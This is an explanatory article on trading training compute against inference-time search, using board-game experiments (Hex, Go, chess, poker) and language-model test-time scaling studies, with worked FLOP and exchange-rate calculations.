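# Trading training compute against inference-time search

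## What is being traded: computing in training or computing at each use

An artificial intelligence (AI) system requires computation both during training and each time someone uses it. The first is called training compute, and the second is called inference compute or, in many papers, test-time compute. Within limits, more of one can substitute for less of the other. For example, a heavily trained system may immediately give an answer that a lightly trained one finds only after working through many possibilities.

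The same choice arises in school arithmetic. A child who spends some weeks memorising the 81 products in the multiplication table up to nine times nine can then answer 7 × 8 in a moment, but can't answer 47 × 86 from the table alone. Long multiplication takes perhaps a few lessons to learn, but it takes more work at each use. Multiplying 47 by 86 requires four single-digit products and several additions to get 4,042. The method works equally well on numbers that nobody in the class has ever multiplied. One could extend the table instead, but the pairs of two-digit numbers alone would add 8,100 entries.

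Long multiplication relies on the small multiplication table for its single-digit products, so a practised pupil recalls those products and works out the rest. In *Amortized Inference in Probabilistic Reasoning*, Gershman and Goodman (2014) similarly discuss why it is worth storing frequent answers before rare ones, and not storing complex answers that can be assembled from simpler stored ones. They contrast this reuse with "memoryless" algorithms, which repeat the whole calculation when the same question comes back.

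Accountants amortize a large expense by spreading it over many years. Amos (2022), in *Tutorial on amortized optimization*, traces the word's use in computing to research on statistical inference, where Stuhlmüller, Taylor and Goodman (2013), in *Learning Stochastic Inverses*, had proposed doing computation in advance to speed up a wide range of later queries. Amortization in this sense means doing the heavy computation once, in training, so that the system can produce each later answer quickly from what it has stored. Inference-time search uses computation on one particular problem while the system is in use, to generate candidate answers or steps, evaluate them and choose among them. Bayesian statisticians use "amortized inference" more narrowly, for training a network to approximate a probability distribution that is too hard to compute directly. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency*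 (2026) acknowledges this narrower meaning when it extends the phrase to language models, whose short correct answers it treats as deliberation already done in training.

Whether amortization saves computing time depends on how often the question recurs. *Amortized Inference of Causal Models via Conditional Fixed-Point Iterations* (2024) describes a network that infers cause-and-effect relations from a dataset. The network took 30 hours to train and then at most a minute per dataset, while an earlier method started afresh on each dataset and took about 30 minutes. Over 360 datasets, the network took 36 hours in total, including training, and the earlier method took roughly 180. Each use of the network saves about 29 minutes, so it takes less total time only after about 62 datasets.

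The choice also depends on how unfamiliar the inputs will be. Unlike a multiplication table, a neural network returns some answer to almost any input, but the answer may be wrong if the input is unlike anything in training. Beren Millidge's *deconfusing direct vs amortised optimization* uses the example of chess. A program that searches through moves and replies needs only the rules and a lot of computing, whereas a program that maps positions straight to moves must first be trained on millions of games, and its play in strange positions depends on how well it generalises. Many strong systems do both. In AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, a trained network guides a search.

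### Training a network, running it and counting the operations

A neural network is a large arithmetic formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. A language model is a neural network that works on tokens, which are short words or pieces of words. Each run of the network, called a forward pass, takes in the text so far and gives a probability for every token that could come next. The program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again. An answer of 1,000 tokens therefore takes about 1,000 forward passes, one after another.

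Training starts from weights with no useful content. In a forward pass, the network predicts the next token of some existing text. A backward pass then computes which small change to each weight would have made the true next token more probable. The training program makes those changes and repeats the process on more text. This pre-training stage uses trillions of tokens and accounts for most of the training compute in many models. Developers often follow it with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a program scores the results, and training reinforces whatever led to success. When people use the finished model, its weights usually stay fixed and it runs only forward passes.

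Compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), each a single addition or multiplication. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) estimates that a forward pass takes about 2N operations per token for a model with N parameters, because each weight is used in one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass takes about twice as many. *CWM* (2025), a report on a model for writing code, explains that this pass has to compute the effect of changes in both the weights and the inputs to each layer. Training therefore takes about 6N operations per token, or 6ND for a run on D tokens.

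*K2-Horizon* (2026), a report by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, gives N and D for a family of open models, so the calculations are easy for four of them.

| Model | Parameters used per token (N) | Pre-training tokens (D) | Pre-training compute (6ND) | One token in use (2N) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9B | 0.88 billion | 5.03 trillion | 2.7 × 10²² | 1.8 × 10⁹ |
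| 36B-A4B | 4.67 billion | 21.92 trillion | 6.1 × 10²³ | 9.3 × 10⁹ |
| 32B | 32.2 billion | 21.92 trillion | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 6.4 × 10¹⁰ |
| 375B-A23B | 23.6 billion | 15.10 trillion | 2.1 × 10²⁴ | 4.7 × 10¹⁰ |

The models with an "A" in their names are mixtures of experts, which hold many alternative blocks of weights and use only a few for each token. For these models, N must count only the active parameters, as *ÜberWeb* (2026) also does in its estimates for other open models. The largest model in the family therefore took half as much pre-training compute as the 32B model, which uses all its weights for every token.

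Dividing 6ND by 2N gives 3D, whatever the size of the model. Pre-training the 32B model took as much compute as processing 66 trillion tokens at inference, or 66 billion answers of 1,000 tokens each. A service giving 100 million such answers a day would take nearly two years to use that much compute. If every answer also came with 20,000 tokens of written reasoning, it would take about a month.

These formulas are approximations. The figure of 4.2 × 10²⁴ leaves out the later training stages, the first of which added about 1.9 trillion tokens. 2N is too low for long texts because the network also compares each new token with the earlier ones. Kaplan and colleagues add a term for this that grows with the length of the text, and for the 32B model it equals 2N at about 61,000 tokens. An estimate for very long reasoning should include it.

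### Ways of spending more at use

Tree search explores a branching set of partial solutions to a problem, scores them and spends more compute on the promising branches. In Go, the branches are moves, and the search runs a trained network thousands of times, as Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) describes. When tree search is applied to language models, the branches are reasoning steps. *Adaptive Parallel Monte Carlo Tree Search for Efficient Test-time Compute Scaling* (2026) uses a second model to score each step.

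In repeated sampling, the model attempts the whole problem many times. The attempts differ because the model chooses each token partly at random. A verifier, a procedure for distinguishing correct answers from wrong ones, then picks out a good attempt.

A reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, is the text a model writes while working towards its answer. Each additional token requires another forward pass, which can use whatever the model has already written, including its mistakes.

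A recurrent block is a group of layers that a network applies repeatedly to the block's own output, so the network can run more iterations at inference without new weights. *Going in circles is the way forward* (2020), a paper on vision, describes a continuum from networks that reach an answer in a single step to ones that approach it over many iterations. According to the paper, the single-step answer is generally somewhat less accurate than the best answer iteration could find.

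Reasoning traces and recurrent iterations are serial because each step needs the result of the one before. Repeated sampling is parallel because no attempt depends on another. Tree search mixes the two. The difference matters even when the total number of operations is the same. At 50 tokens a second, 64 attempts of 1,000 tokens take 20 seconds if enough processors are free to run them at once, while one trace of 64,000 tokens takes 21 minutes. However, the long trace can build on its intermediate results, while each short attempt has to start from the beginning.

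For repeated sampling, the usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts is correct. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, then pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. A hundred attempts give a pass@k of 63% when p = 1%, but only 1% when p = 0.01%, in which case reaching 63% takes ten thousand attempts. A benchmark contains both easier and harder problems, so the easier ones are solved quickly and the rest take many more attempts. *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026) reports that each further problem solved often takes exponentially more compute.

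A high pass@k is useful only to someone who can tell which attempt succeeded. Software tests and computer-checked proofs can show this reliably for some tasks. For other tasks, developers take the most common final answer or train a verifier. *Granularity-Regulated Adaptive Computational Efficiency for Optimal Verification in Test-Time Scaling* (2026) distinguishes outcome reward models, which learn from whether whole solutions were right, from process reward models, which score individual steps.

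Verifier errors limit how accurate the method can be. Suppose a model is right 1% of the time, and its verifier accepts every correct answer and 1% of the wrong ones. About half of the accepted answers are then wrong, and more sampling doesn't change that share. Better verifiers can also save time. *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (2026) describes a verifier that reads all the candidates together and allows generation to stop early. It matched the best baseline's peak accuracy on a mathematics benchmark with about half the delay.

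### Reading a curve of equal performance

To compare the two uses of compute, researchers plot training compute on the horizontal axis and inference compute per problem on the vertical axis. Each point represents a system run in a particular way, and a curve joins the points that reach the same score. Moving left along a curve means making up for less training compute with more inference compute. Both axes are logarithmic, so each order of magnitude, or factor of ten, covers the same distance.

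The exchange rate is the factor by which one kind of compute must grow to make up for a tenfold cut in the other at equal performance. If inference compute must rise by 1.5 orders of magnitude for each order of magnitude cut from training, a tenfold cut in training requires about 32 times as much inference on every problem. The direction of the exchange matters when comparing published figures. Forethought estimates that ten times more inference improves performance as much as 0.5 to 1 order of magnitude more pre-training. If the slope holds in the other direction, a tenfold cut in training requires 10 to 100 times as much inference.

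MIRI Technical Governance Team's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* gives an example from GPQA-diamond, a set of hard science questions. To score 70%, models in one band of training compute needed 111,300 tokens at use, and models with a tenth of the training compute needed 1.6 million. That is 14 times as many tokens, or about 1.2 orders of magnitude (the paper says 1.4). If the less trained models were also smaller, each of their tokens took fewer operations, so they needed less than 14 times as much compute at use.

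A single exchange rate between training and inference compute holds only along a straight part of the curve. The research group Epoch AI writes the trade as f(T, I) = f(T/x, I·xᶜ), meaning that output stays the same when training compute T is divided by x and inference compute I is multiplied by xᶜ. Epoch AI suggests that c is around 1, with substantial uncertainty, and that the trade usually works over no more than a few orders of magnitude. Beyond that range, the curve bends towards vertical at one end, where no amount of extra inference makes up for a further cut in training, and towards flat at the other, where more training no longer reduces the inference needed.

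The curve alone does not show which point is cheapest, because the cost of training compute, on the horizontal axis, is shared among all users, while the cost of inference compute, on the vertical axis, recurs with each problem. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that billions of expected queries favour a better-trained model, while a small number of very valuable queries can justify heavy computing on each. Inference is also easier to adjust. A user can use a thousand times more compute on one difficult proof and nothing extra on the next request, whereas additional training applies to all requests together.

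Anyone who has to choose a system, or judge somebody else's choice, therefore needs answers to questions such as these:

- What is the exchange rate for this kind of task, and over what span does it hold?
- Does the next unit of compute do more good in reinforcement learning or in longer thinking at use?
- How large should a model be, and how long should its training last, given the expected number of uses, the acceptable waiting time and the price of a token?
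- How can developers move an ability from slow search into the weights of a faster model, for instance by distillation (training one model on another's outputs), or build a network that solves harder problems by iterating longer?
- Is a trained network recalling its answers or searching for them, and does more computing at use make training favour mesa-optimizers, networks that run a search of their own towards some internal objective?

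## Measuring the exchange rate in board games

Board games give the cleanest measurements of the exchange rate. Every game has a clear result, so one rating scale can cover all players, from random to perfect. Researchers can also vary how many positions a trained network evaluates before each move while keeping its weights fixed.

The usual scale is the Elo rating, which Arpad Elo developed for human chess players. It turns the gap between two ratings into an expected score, with a win counting as 1 and a draw as half. Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, give the expected score of player i against player j as

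Eᵢ = 1 / (1 + 10^((rⱼ − rᵢ)/400)).

A player rated 200 points above an opponent should score 76%, and one rated 400 points above should score 91%. Only rating differences matter, so adding 1,000 points to every rating changes no prediction. Each additional 400 points multiplies a player's predicted odds of winning by ten, so if a program gains a fixed number of points with each tenfold increase in compute, its odds against a fixed opponent grow as a power of compute.

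Two-player games in which one side's gain is always the other's loss have another advantage. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher who earlier built poker programs, explains in Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations* that self-play in these games converges on a strategy that no opponent can beat on average. Self-play therefore has a definite target, which Brown says it lacks in areas such as mathematics.

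### How AlphaZero turns search into training

Most of these measurements use AlphaZero or close relatives of it. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, introduced the method with AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that started from random play and used no human games. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) then applied it to chess and shogi under the name AlphaZero. Training repeats a loop:

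1. The network takes in a position and outputs a probability for each move, together with an estimate of who will win.
2. A tree search improves on this proposal by running many simulations. Each simulation starts from the current position and repeatedly follows the move with the highest sum of two numbers. One is the average estimate of the positions already explored beyond that move. The other is a bonus, which is larger for moves the network thinks likely and shrinks as the search revisits them.
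3. When a simulation reaches a position that is new to the tree, the network evaluates it once, and the program updates the averages along the path.
4. After a set number of simulations (1,600 in AlphaGo Zero), the program chooses a move, favouring those the search visited most.
5. When the game is over, training adjusts the weights so that the network's probabilities move closer to the search's visit counts and its estimates closer to the actual result. The improved network then guides the next round of games.

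Researchers also call this scheme expert iteration, with the search as the expert and the network as the apprentice. Each round amortizes the search by training the network to produce in one forward pass roughly what the search found with 1,600 simulations. The next search then starts from the improved network. After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero won 100–0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

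Nearly all the training compute in this method goes to search. Neumann and Gros count about 2,000 forward passes in self-play for every backward pass in their runs. The exchange rate in these games is therefore between search done in advance, on positions from practice games, and search done during play, on the current position.

### Jones's experiments with Hex

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) measured the trade-off between training compute and inference-time search in Hex. Two players take turns placing tokens on a rhombic board, and the first to connect their own two sides wins. The rules are simple and work on a board of any size. An existing program, MoHex, plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9, so Jones could set perfect play at zero Elo and give weaker players negative ratings.

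Jones trained about 200 networks on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. The smallest network had one layer with a single neuron, and the largest had eight layers of 1,024. Every search during training used 64 nodes, where a node is one position in the search tree. Jones saved 2,800 copies of the networks over the course of training and had them play one another. Each pair played 1,024 games, and each network played each colour in half of them. Training took about 500 GPU-hours, and the roughly 700 million games between saved copies took about 100.

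For each amount of training compute, Jones took the best rating that any saved copy had reached. On every board, the resulting curve is flat at the level of random play, climbs steadily, then flattens at perfect play. While it climbs, ten times more training compute adds about 500 Elo, enough for an expected score of 95% against the less trained player. Each step up in board size multiplies the compute needed for perfect play by seven.

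Jones also notes that a player with twice its opponent's compute wins about two-thirds of the time. He compares this with a toy game in which each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of compute, and the highest number wins. A player with twice as many draws wins this game two-thirds of the time. Perhaps more compute in Hex likewise gives a player more attempts at finding a good strategy, though Jones says the match may be a coincidence. The match is also only approximate, because, as Neumann and Gros point out, a two-thirds win rate corresponds to a smaller slope than the one in Jones's data. The slope would be 400 Elo per tenfold increase in compute, but Jones's is 500, at which the player with twice the compute should win 70% of the time.

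Jones tested saved 9×9 networks with search trees of between 1 and 512 nodes, without training them further. Each network's rating rose along an S-shaped curve as its tree grew. He then plotted the smallest combinations of training and search compute that reached each of a series of Elo levels. On logarithmic axes, these lines of equal Elo are roughly straight. Each tenfold increase in training compute cuts the search compute needed for the same Elo by a factor of about 15, until the tree is down to a single node and the network plays without looking ahead.

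A tenfold cut in training requires 15 times as much search, and a tenfold cut in search requires about seven times as much training.

What this means in practice depends on the absolute amounts. Jones found that a network with about 500,000 weights can play 9×9 Hex perfectly, and he puts one evaluation by it at about 500,000 operations. Suppose such a network, trained with 10¹⁵ operations, needs 450 nodes per move to reach some target rating. At Jones's rate, more training would change the requirement as follows:

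| Training compute | Nodes per move | Search compute per move |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ | 450 | 2.3 × 10⁸ |
| 10¹⁶ | 30 | 1.5 × 10⁷ |
| 10¹⁷ | 2 | 1.0 × 10⁶ |

Going from the first row to the second takes 9 × 10¹⁵ extra training operations and saves 2.1 × 10⁸ operations per move, so the savings match the extra training after about 43 million moves. Going from the second row to the third requires about 6.4 billion moves, 150 times as many, because the extra training is ten times as large and the saving per move is 15 times smaller. Each further round of training therefore needs far heavier use to justify it, even with a constant exchange rate.

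Jones had expected compute during play to be much "cheaper" than compute in training, and was surprised at how easily one replaces the other. His explanation is that a search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve the network's play across all the positions it might face. In the table's first row, training takes more than four million times as much compute as choosing one move.

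Other games have different slopes. Neumann and Gros trained AlphaZero players for Connect Four and for Pentago, a game in which players try to line up five tokens and rotate a quarter of the board after each move. In both games, ten times more training compute added about 220 Elo, less than half of Jones's figure. The researchers don't know why, but they suggest that the difference may come from the games themselves or from how the networks grew, since Jones made his both deeper and wider while they made theirs only wider.

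They also gave Connect Four networks of different sizes the same amount of compute per move, so larger networks ran fewer simulations. Larger networks played better up to a certain size, after which this trend stopped holding. That size increased with the compute available per move. A large network can therefore be a poor choice for a program that has to move quickly, even if it is stronger than a smaller one when both run the same number of simulations.

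### Go, chess and poker with the search switched off

Another kind of experiment removes the search altogether. This measures how much a particular search improves play, but doesn't give a full curve of equal performance.

For Go, Silver and colleagues trained a larger AlphaGo Zero network for 40 days and rated it with and without search. It reached 5,185 Elo with five seconds of search per move and 3,055 without search. By the Elo formula, the network alone would beat the full program about once in 200,000 games. But the network alone was only 89 points below the 2015 version of AlphaGo, which had beaten the European champion using a search spread over 176 graphics processors. Better training and network design had almost made up for the lack of search.

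At Jones's slope for Hex, the network alone would need about 18,000 times more training compute to close the gap of 2,130 points, and at Neumann and Gros's slope it would need several billion times more. These estimates are so far apart that neither slope is a useful guide to Go.

*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang et al., 2024) describes an attempt to store as much of a chess search as possible in a network's weights. The researchers took the positions from ten million human games and had Stockfish 16, a leading chess engine, spend 50 milliseconds evaluating each legal move. This produced 15.3 billion estimates and would have taken a single copy of Stockfish about 8,864 days. They then trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the estimates. To play, the program runs the network once for each legal move, around 30 times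 in a typical position, and picks the move with the best prediction without examining the opponent's replies.

The largest transformer, with 270 million parameters, reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2,895 in fast games against humans on the website Lichess. Memorisation can't explain this, because almost every game soon reaches positions that were not in the training data. But the program had some help from Stockfish. When its top five moves all seemed almost certain to win, it played the one Stockfish chose, because otherwise it tended to switch between winning plans without finishing the game.

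Ruoss and colleagues also held a tournament that included AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on the same method. They ran both with and without search:

| Program | Network picks the move directly | Network rates the available moves | 400 simulations per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1,777 | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2,292 | 2,418 | 2,858 |
| 270-million-parameter transformer | – | 2,299 | – |

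Searching with 400 simulations, instead of rating the available moves once, adds 478 points for AlphaZero and 440 for Leela. Without search, Leela scores 2,418, only 52 points below AlphaZero with search. Leela's stronger network therefore makes up for most of what AlphaZero gains from search, but this doesn't give an exchange rate because Leela's developers had not reported how much training its network received. The transformer remained 412 points behind the Stockfish setting that had produced its training data. Increasing its size from 9 million to 270 million parameters had added only 274 points, and Ruoss and colleagues doubt that size alone would close the rest of the gap.

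Networks designed for chess have done better. The Leela team's transformer, from *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), outperforms the one by Ruoss and colleagues at a similar size and with fewer operations. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) examines BT4, a later Leela network that plays at grandmaster level while choosing each move in a single forward pass. In a small test, it won all five games against a human rated above 2,100. Such a network may still do something like looking ahead within its layers, but it doesn't need a separate search program to play at this level.

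The largest claim for search comes from poker. In a TED talk transcribed by VoiceTube, Brown recalls that letting his program think for 20 seconds in a hand improved its play as much as making the model 100,000 times larger and training it 100,000 times longer. The program had practised on almost a trillion hands and had previously spent about 10 milliseconds on each decision, so the thinking time was about 2,000 times longer.

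Brown's lecture slides, *RL for LLMs* (2026), attribute the comparison to his work with Tuomas Sandholm. In *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (2017), Brown and Sandholm started with strategies computed in advance for a simplified game, which groups similar hands into "buckets" and plays all the hands in a bucket the same way. More buckets make the strategy more precise, but also larger and slower to compute. Their search method, subgame solving, starts partway through a hand and computes a more detailed strategy for the rest of it. They measured exploitability, the average amount an ideal opponent could win per hand, in thousandths of the big blind (a compulsory bet), so lower numbers are better. The table gives their results for two simplified forms of Texas hold'em, with the most effective version of subgame solving in each.

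| Game | Buckets | Strategy computed in advance | With subgame solving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large flop hold'em | 200 | 283.7 | 49.1 |
| Large flop hold'em | 30,000 | 41.4 | 8.8 |
| Turn hold'em | 200 | 684.6 | 113.3 |
| Turn hold'em | 20,000 | 345.5 | 70.7 |

In flop hold'em, 200 buckets with solving are almost as good as 30,000 without it, so the search is worth a little less than a 150-fold increase in buckets. The search is worth far more in turn hold'em, where a hundredfold increase in buckets only halves exploitability, while solving cuts it to a sixth. If each further hundredfold increase halved exploitability again, matching the search would take about 180,000 times as many buckets, which is close to Brown's figure.

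That estimate extrapolates more than three orders of magnitude beyond the largest strategy in the table, and it is probably too high. Turn hold'em has about 55 million distinct situations for each sequence of bets, so a strategy with that many buckets would lose nothing by grouping hands. Exploitability must therefore fall faster than the trend as the number of buckets approaches 55 million. The figure of 100,000 is a rough estimate for one kind of poker, and it reflects the size of the strategy more directly than the compute used to train it.

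Searching can also make a poker strategy worse. The opponent's cards are hidden, and the simplest form of subgame solving assumes the opponent has played as the precomputed strategy predicts. In large flop hold'em with 30,000 buckets, this method raised exploitability from 41.4 to 396.8. Brown and Sandholm used their improved methods in Libratus, which beat four leading professionals by 14.7 big blinds per 100 hands in 2017, whereas their 2015 program had lost to professionals by 9.1. The two matches don't isolate the effect of search, because Libratus also had a new method for computing its strategy in advance.

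### What can distort the measurement

Curves flatten near perfect play because there is little left to gain. Two programs that both play perfectly get the same rating, even if one uses a hundred times more compute than it needs. Including such programs in the fit makes additional compute look less useful than it is at lower levels of play. Neumann and Gros therefore left out networks within about ten points of a perfect Connect Four player when they fitted the effect of network size.

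Nobody knows exactly what Elo rating perfect chess play would have. *truth from zero* (2017), a blog post on chess ratings, assumes that slightly randomised versions of the best programs would score at least 10–15% against any opponent. By the Elo formula, perfect play would then be rated at most about 300 to 380 points above those programs.

The size of the search during training matters too. Jones trained all his networks on 64-node searches, including those that later played with 1 node or 512, as *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) notes in its own fit to his data. His exchange rate therefore describes the effect of changing the search size after training. A developer who planned to use 512 nodes in play might train the network differently. Larger searches during training would give it better moves to learn from, but each practice game would take more compute. Neumann and Gros list the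 search size among the settings that could change their slopes.

The value of a node also varies between programs. Jones modified the search so that it needed far fewer nodes, and trained with 64 where AlphaGo Zero used 1,600. Measuring the exchange rate in operations accounts for differences in the compute each node takes, but the rate still depends on how well the search uses each node.

Larger networks sometimes play worse, in which case there is no sensible exchange rate to measure. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) links this to games in which endgame positions are among the most frequent. It gives evidence that larger networks in these games get better at endgame positions but somewhat worse at early ones, which matter more to the outcome.

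Elo ratings also depend on the pool of opponents. Ruoss and colleagues rated their transformer at 2,895 against humans on Lichess but only 2,299 against other programs there. They suggest that programs exploit its occasional tactical mistakes more severely, that humans resign lost positions while programs play on, and that the two pools may not share a common scale. Rating lists for chess engines also differ. In 2017, according to *truth from zero*, one list rated Stockfish at 3,226 while another rated a version of it above 3,400.

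*How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) reports that Stockfish was rated 3,652 on one engine list in April 2026, and mentions the transformer's rating of 2,895 in the same passage. The two ratings come from different player pools, so the 757-point difference doesn't measure the value of search.

Testing the same players against different opponents can show how much their ratings depend on the pool. When Jones rated all his saved networks again using only games against a single top player, the slope rose from 510 to 600 Elo per tenfold increase in training compute. Neumann and Gros made weaker versions of a perfect Connect Four solver by adding randomness to its moves, then rated their networks only through games against these versions. The effect of network size barely changed.

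## Measuring the exchange rate in language-model reasoning

Researchers usually measure a language model's reasoning by its score on a benchmark. An exchange rate based on such scores applies only to that kind of task and to one way of using the extra compute. In the board game Hex, Jones found that making up for a tenfold cut in training compute required about 15 times as much search. Estimates for language models range from almost no extra compute to 100 times as much. This spread comes partly from real differences between tasks and partly from different ways of counting compute.

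### How to take the measurement

1. Choose a task with answers that someone can mark, and sort its questions by difficulty. An average over easy and hard questions can hide opposite results.
2. Choose how to spend the extra compute at use, for example on longer reasoning or more attempts, and find the best settings for each budget. *SETS* (2025) tests every combination of its settings, keeps the most accurate one at each average cost and joins these points into a curve.
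3. Count the operations in training and in use. Counting tokens isn't enough if the models differ in size.
4. Find the inference compute at which the less trained model reaches the same score as the more trained one.
5. Report the smallest and largest amounts of compute tested, since the rate may not hold outside that range.

The third step takes some care. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, estimate the operations for one token as

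2 × (N + 2 × layers × width × context length),

where N is the number of parameters and the width is the number of values the network holds for each token. They count the prompt only once, however many attempts follow, because the attempts can share that work. With a prompt of 2,000 tokens and 100 attempts of 1,000 tokens each, the model therefore processes 102,000 tokens, not 300,000. The more detailed formula in *Scale or Reason?* (2025) has terms that grow with the square of the prompt's length, so doubling a long prompt more than doubles the operations. A verifier's operations belong in the count too. If the verifier is as large as the model and reads every attempt, it roughly doubles the total.

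### Estimates from 2023 and 2024

Villalobos and Atkinson (2023) made an early survey of techniques for trading between training and inference compute. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* reproduces their table, which gives the longest span, in orders of magnitude, over which each technique works. The last column below divides the inference span by the training span and converts the result into a factor.

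| Technique | Span in training | Span in inference | Extra inference for a tenfold cut in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing the balance of model size and training data | 1.2 | 0.7 | 4 times |
| Tree search in game-playing programs | 1.6 | 1.6 | 10 times |
| Pruning (removing weights) | about 1 | about 1 | about 10 times |
| Repeated sampling, cheap verification | 3 | 6 | 100 times |
| Repeated sampling, expensive verification | 1 | 1.45 | 28 times |
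| Chain of thought | – | – | – |

These factors are averages over a whole span, and the rate is better at one end than at the other. As a rule of thumb, Villalobos and Atkinson suggest that each technique saves about one order of magnitude of one kind of compute in exchange for somewhat more than one of the other. Repeated sampling, when verification takes little compute, has by far the longest span but the worst rate, since a thousandfold cut in training compute requires a million times as much inference compute. The survey has no figures for chain of thought, which has since become one of the main ways to use extra compute.

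Brown and colleagues studied repeated sampling by having models attempt each problem up to 10,000 times on two sets of mathematics word problems (GSM8K and the harder MATH), a set of formal proofs (MiniF2F) and a set of competitive programming problems (CodeContests). On SWE-bench Lite, where the task is to repair real software, they stopped at 250 attempts. They measured coverage, the share of problems for which at least one attempt was correct.

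On SWE-bench Lite, coverage rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250, while the best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%. Some of the largest gains came from very weak models, such as Pythia-160M, whose coverage on MATH rose from 0.27% to 57%. But sampling can't make up for training that leaves a model with practically no chance of success. No model in the Pythia family solved a single CodeContests problem in 10,000 attempts, which Brown and colleagues suspect is because the models' training data contained little code.

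Within a model family, coverage curves plotted against the logarithm of the number of attempts have nearly the same shape and differ mainly by a horizontal shift. A weaker model therefore needs roughly the same multiple of a stronger model's attempts whether the target coverage is 20% or 60%, and this consistency makes an exchange rate meaningful.

Brown and colleagues also compared two Llama 3 models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, using the same number of inference operations for each. The larger model uses about nine times as many operations per token, so the smaller one gets about nine attempts for each attempt by the larger one. The smaller model always had higher coverage on GSM8K, MATH and MiniF2F, while the larger one was almost always better on CodeContests. On the first three benchmarks, the smaller model therefore made up for its lighter training without using more inference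 operations than the larger one, provided that something could pick out the correct attempt.

*Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) included training compute in the comparison. The researchers gave Google's PaLM 2-S* extra inference compute on 500 MATH questions and compared it with a model about 14 times larger that answered each question once. The smaller model used the extra compute either to revise its answers or to search for solutions with a verifier that scored each step. The researchers had first trained models specially for both methods.

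They assumed that both models train on the same data. If the larger model has M times as many parameters, it takes M times as many operations both to train and to run. The smaller model can spend everything it saves in training on longer work at use. Using 6N operations per training token and 2N per token in use, the two totals match when the smaller model generates

M + 3(M − 1)/R

tokens for each token from the larger one. R is the number of tokens the larger model would generate over its working life, divided by the number of training tokens. For M = 14, the three values of R in the experiment give these budgets:

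| R | Smaller model's tokens per token from the larger model | Smaller model's operations at use, relative to the larger model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | 258 | 18 times |
| 0.79 | 63 | 4.5 times |
| 22 | 16 | 1.1 times |

When a model is heavily used, the compute saved by training a smaller one is spread over many answers, so the smaller model's budget per answer is barely larger than the bigger model's. At R = 22, the smaller model still did better on easy questions, making up for 14 times less training compute with only about 1.1 times as many operations per answer as the bigger model. At low R, it also did better on questions of medium difficulty and on some hard ones. On the hardest questions, extra compute during inference helped very little, and it was better to spend it on training.

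"Hard" here means hard for the smaller model. Snell and colleagues had it attempt each question 2,048 times and sorted the questions into five groups by the share of correct answers. The model almost never gets questions in the hardest group right, so further attempts add little. With a stronger starting model, the same question might belong to an easier group and have a different exchange rate.

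The best method also depended on difficulty. Easy questions did best when the whole budget went to successive revisions, while harder ones did better with a mixture of revisions and fresh attempts. By choosing the method to suit the question, the researchers could outperform simple repeated sampling with as little as a quarter of the compute, for example 64 attempts instead of 256. But they didn't count the 2,048 attempts used to judge each question's difficulty, which is about eight times the largest budget in the table. The comparison with the larger model also doesn't show how well that model would have done with some search.

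### Measurements with current models

Fernando Ruiloba Portilla's August 2026 analysis for the MIRI Technical Governance Team uses public benchmark results for many models. Ruiloba Portilla sorted the models into bands of training compute, each half an order of magnitude wide, and grouped the runs in each band by how many tokens they used. The ten best scores in each group gave one point on that band's curve. The curves cross 70% on GPQA-diamond at 111,300 tokens for one band and 1.6 million for a band with a tenth of the training compute. These are the figures mentioned earlier, and both are totals for a run of the whole benchmark.

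The ratio of the two token counts is 14.4, or 1.16 orders of magnitude, although the post gives 1.4. 1.16 is still within the range of 1 to 2 that the post attributes to Villalobos and Atkinson, but near the bottom.

Converting this rate from tokens to operations requires an assumption about model size. If developers increase model size and training data in equal proportion, model size grows with the square root of training compute, because training compute is 6ND. A tenfold cut in training compute then makes the model √10, or about 3.2, times smaller. Each token takes 3.2 times fewer operations, so 14.4 times as many tokens take only about 4.5 times as many operations (0.66 orders of magnitude).

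The answer depends heavily on that assumption:

| Effect of a tenfold cut in training on the model | Operations per token | Increase in operations at use |
|---|---|---|
| Same size, ten times less data | unchanged | 14 times |
| Shrinks at the rate seen in OpenAI's gpt-oss models | 1.4 times fewer | 10 times |
| Size and data both shrink by √10 | 3.2 times fewer | 4.5 times |
| Ten times smaller, same data | 10 times fewer | 1.4 times |

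The second row comes from a pair of mixture-of-experts models released together. The larger, gpt-oss-120b, took about nine times as much training compute as gpt-oss-20b but uses 5.1 billion parameters per token, compared with 3.6 billion for the smaller model. For models like these, the square-root rule underestimates the compute needed for extra thinking on the smaller model. The last row follows Snell and colleagues' assumption that only the model's size changes.

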